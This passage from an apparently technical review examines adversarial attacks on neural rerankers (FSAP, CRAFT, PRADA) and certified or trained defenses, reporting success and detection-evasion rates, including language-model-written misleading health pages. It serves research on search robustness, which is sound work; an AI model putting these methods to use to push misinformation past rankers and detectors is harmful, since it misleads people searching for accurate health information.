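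Attackers have already adapted to the general-purpose filters, since PAT and IDEM are both designed to produce natural-sounding text. The perplexity filter's poor results on IDEM are therefore a better guide to its future performance than its results on PRADA.

For CertDR and RobustMask, the attacker should search for changes that raise the average score over many randomly altered copies of a document, because that average decides the ranking. Levine and Feizi ran this kind of test on images, and their results suggest that a masked reranker might also be more resistant than a corrected certificate could prove.

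### What a certificate settles

A valid certificate makes adaptive testing unnecessary for the attacks it covers. Once CertDR has certified a ranked list, an attacker cannot move a lower-ranked document into the top K by substituting permitted synonyms, even if they know the model's parameters, the perturbation sets and the certificate, and try every combination. The only exception is the small chance that the defender's sampling gave a wrong result.

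However, the proof applies to the exact average over all random copies, which a search engine can only estimate. If it ranks with 100 copies to save time, the standard deviation of each score can be as high as 0.05. A document whose true average could never put it in the top ten might then occasionally appear there by chance. Reusing the same random choices for a document would make the ranking stable but not make the estimate more accurate.

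An attacker can also choose queries whose lists have no certificate, and the large majority of lists have none. Wu and colleagues left these lists out of their PRADA test, so the test does not measure how well smoothing protects them.

Attackers can still insert words or use substitutes from outside the synonym sets. A single outside word can remove the guarantee entirely. If its perturbation set has no overlap with that of the word it replaces, o_d is 1 and the ceiling on the document's score rises to 1, whatever the score was before. With a real reranker, the score may still change little.

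### New documents written from examples

*Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) introduced few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP). The attacker shows a language model a few misleading documents with their queries, and the model writes a new misleading document for a target query. The examples may concern the target query or unrelated ones. The attacker doesn't need access to the reranker and doesn't train any model.

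The experiments used 49 health questions from TREC tracks on misinformation, such as whether vitamin D can cure COVID-19. For each question, human assessors had labeled web documents as helpful or harmful. GPT-4o wrote the new documents from three examples. Four models then ranked them: monoBERT, monoT5 and two OpenAI embedding models used as dense retrievers.

Bigdeli and colleagues found that new documents generated with examples from unrelated queries outranked an average of about 90% of helpful documents across the rankers, and 97.2% for monoT5 on the 2021 questions. Paraphrases of existing harmful documents often outranked less than 50%. Documents that GPT-4o wrote from only the question and the false position to defend ranked about as well as FSAP's and outranked 99.2% in one case, so the examples add little to the ranking.

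The examples seem to help more with avoiding detection. The study used GPT-4o itself as the detector, prompting it to judge whether a document was adversarial. FSAP's documents passed 82.9% of the time on the 2020 questions and 94.3% on the 2021 ones. Documents written without examples passed less than half the time on the 2020 questions and 83.4% on the 2021 ones. The study did not train a classifier on FSAP's output, although trained classifiers were the only useful detectors in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

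Some documents may have escaped detection because they didn't defend the false claim, and such documents don't help the attacker either. On the 2020 questions, only 67.9% of the documents GPT-4o wrote from unrelated examples took the intended false position. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figure was 31.1%, and 97.9% of its documents passed the detector.

The high ranking is also less surprising than it sounds, because a reranker estimates relevance, and a page written to address one question usually matches it better than a general news article does. An accurate page written by GPT-4o might have ranked just as high, but the study did not include that comparison. Its results show that these rankers do not reliably favor accurate pages, which is a different problem from sensitivity to small changes in wording.

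### A language model trained on the reranker's responses

*Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues (May 2026), presents CRAFT, an attack that inserts one sentence into a document and leaves the rest unchanged. A language model proposes sentences, using the five top-ranked documents as context. Each sentence must contain at least five terms connected with the query but must not answer it. The attacker inserts each sentence at different positions and checks the document's new rank, and the model revises its proposals for up to five rounds.

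The most successful sentences then serve as training data for another language model. In a final stage, called direct preference optimization, this model is trained to favor sentences that lift a document into the top ten over sentences that narrowly fail to. Among MS MARCO documents that started at ranks 51 to 100, this stage raised the share reaching the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5% for the stronger of two models, which was built on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Even among documents from the bottom five of 1,000 candidates, 22.2% reached the top ten.

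In one example, a passage about tax forms ranked 72nd for the query "learn how to fill out income tax return". IDEM's sentence moved it to 60th, and CRAFT's moved it to fourth. The acceptability filter scored CRAFT's version at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the original.

CRAFT needs more access to the reranker than Bigdeli and colleagues suggest. They write that the trained model needs no further contact with its target, but their procedure for producing the final documents samples several sentences, ranks every version with the target and keeps the best one. Building the training data takes even more requests, because it covers 10,000 query-document pairs, with several positions and sentences for each. A search engine that limits automated requests could slow this stage, although an attacker could use a public reranker instead.

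The CRAFT study tested only general-purpose detectors, none of them trained on CRAFT's output. CRAFT's documents passed the acceptability filter more often than those of the competing attacks, and their average perplexity was 42.5, compared with 45.1 for the originals. In a test of 100 documents, the older spamicity filter flagged about as many of CRAFT's documents as originals. Because the trained models are public, a defender could generate as many examples as needed to train a classifier, which might then recognize the style of CRAFT's sentences. The attacker could respond by retraining with the detector's output as part of the preference.

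### Transfer to language-model rerankers

Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the documents they had made for one cross-encoder, MiniLM, on four other rankers. One was RankZephyr, a seven-billion-parameter language model that reads a group of passages and writes out their order. The table shows the share of documents from ranks 51 to 100 that reached the top ten.

| Ranker | Type | PRADA, MS MARCO | IDEM, MS MARCO | CRAFT, MS MARCO | CRAFT, TREC DL 2019 |
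|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (original target) | Cross-encoder | 1.2% | 32.1% | 44.5% | 79.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 2.7% | 31.2% | 43.1% | 72.3% |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 2.0% | 30.7% | 43.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Embedding model | 1.8% | 16.3% | 27.6% | 53.7% |
| RankZephyr | Language model | 0.3% | 9.6% | 19.0% | 41.1% |

CRAFT succeeds almost as often when transferred to another cross-encoder, but a little less than half as often when transferred to RankZephyr. The starting ranks come from MiniLM, so some documents may have started higher on the other rankers. Higher starting ranks can't explain much of CRAFT's success, because PRADA altered the same kind of documents and almost none of them ended up in the top ten.

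PRADA's synonym swaps transfer to other models far worse than CRAFT's changes. Only 25.4% of PRADA's documents rose at all on RankZephyr, compared with 59.8% on MiniLM, and its documents fell 1.6 places on average. On RankZephyr, 88.7% of CRAFT's documents rose, and the average gain across all its documents was 38 places. PRADA's swaps seem to exploit peculiarities of one model, while CRAFT adds topical cues that many models treat as signs of relevance.

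Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the lower success on RankZephyr to its greater robustness. The way RankZephyr processes a list may also contribute. It sorts 20 passages at a time and then moves up the list by ten places, so a passage from far down has to reach the upper half of each successive group. The test also reused documents made for a different model. An attacker who trained CRAFT on RankZephyr's own rankings might do considerably better, so 19.0% is not necessarily the highest success rate possible.

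### How far defenses against substitution apply

CertDR's guarantee does not cover CRAFT, because CRAFT inserts words. A certificate based on deleting words, like CERT-ED's, covers insertions but would be too weak against an inserted sentence. Suppose CRAFT adds 15 words and the defender makes copies of the passage, deleting each word with a probability of 0.9. All the added words disappear in 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the copies. In the other 79%, the score could be as high as 1. A passage with an average score of 0.10 could then reach 0.21 × 0.10 + 0.79 = 0.81, so the certificate could guarantee that the passage stays below the tenth document only if that document scored above 0.81.

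FSAP is even further from the definition of a substitution attack, because there is no original document d. PIAT trains a reranker to score an altered document like its original, so there is no original score to restore when the whole document is new. The test of Search in the Model included FSAP and found a large reduction in successful attacks. However, it used MS MARCO and counted how often an attacked document rose above its earlier rank, so the researchers must have adapted FSAP to start from existing documents. Their figures therefore do not apply directly to the newly written health pages.

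Adversarial training could use CRAFT's sentences in place of synonym swaps. Tamber and colleagues nearly eliminated successful injections by training on injected text, but that text was an unrelated sentence or the query itself. CRAFT's sentences fit both the passage and the query, so they are harder to distinguish from an honest author's useful addition. None of the rankers in the CRAFT experiments had a defense, and it remains unknown how much training on CRAFT's sentences would help.

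Moving to a reranker like RankZephyr would also make some defenses harder to use. RankZephyr outputs an order instead of a separate score for each document, so there are no scores for CertDR and RobustMask to average or for PIAT to compare in its losses. CertDR's proof also assumes that altering one document doesn't change the scores of the others, but RankZephyr processes passages in groups of 20, and an altered passage can affect how it ranks the rest of the group. A detector that checks each document separately would work as before if its training data included the new attacks.
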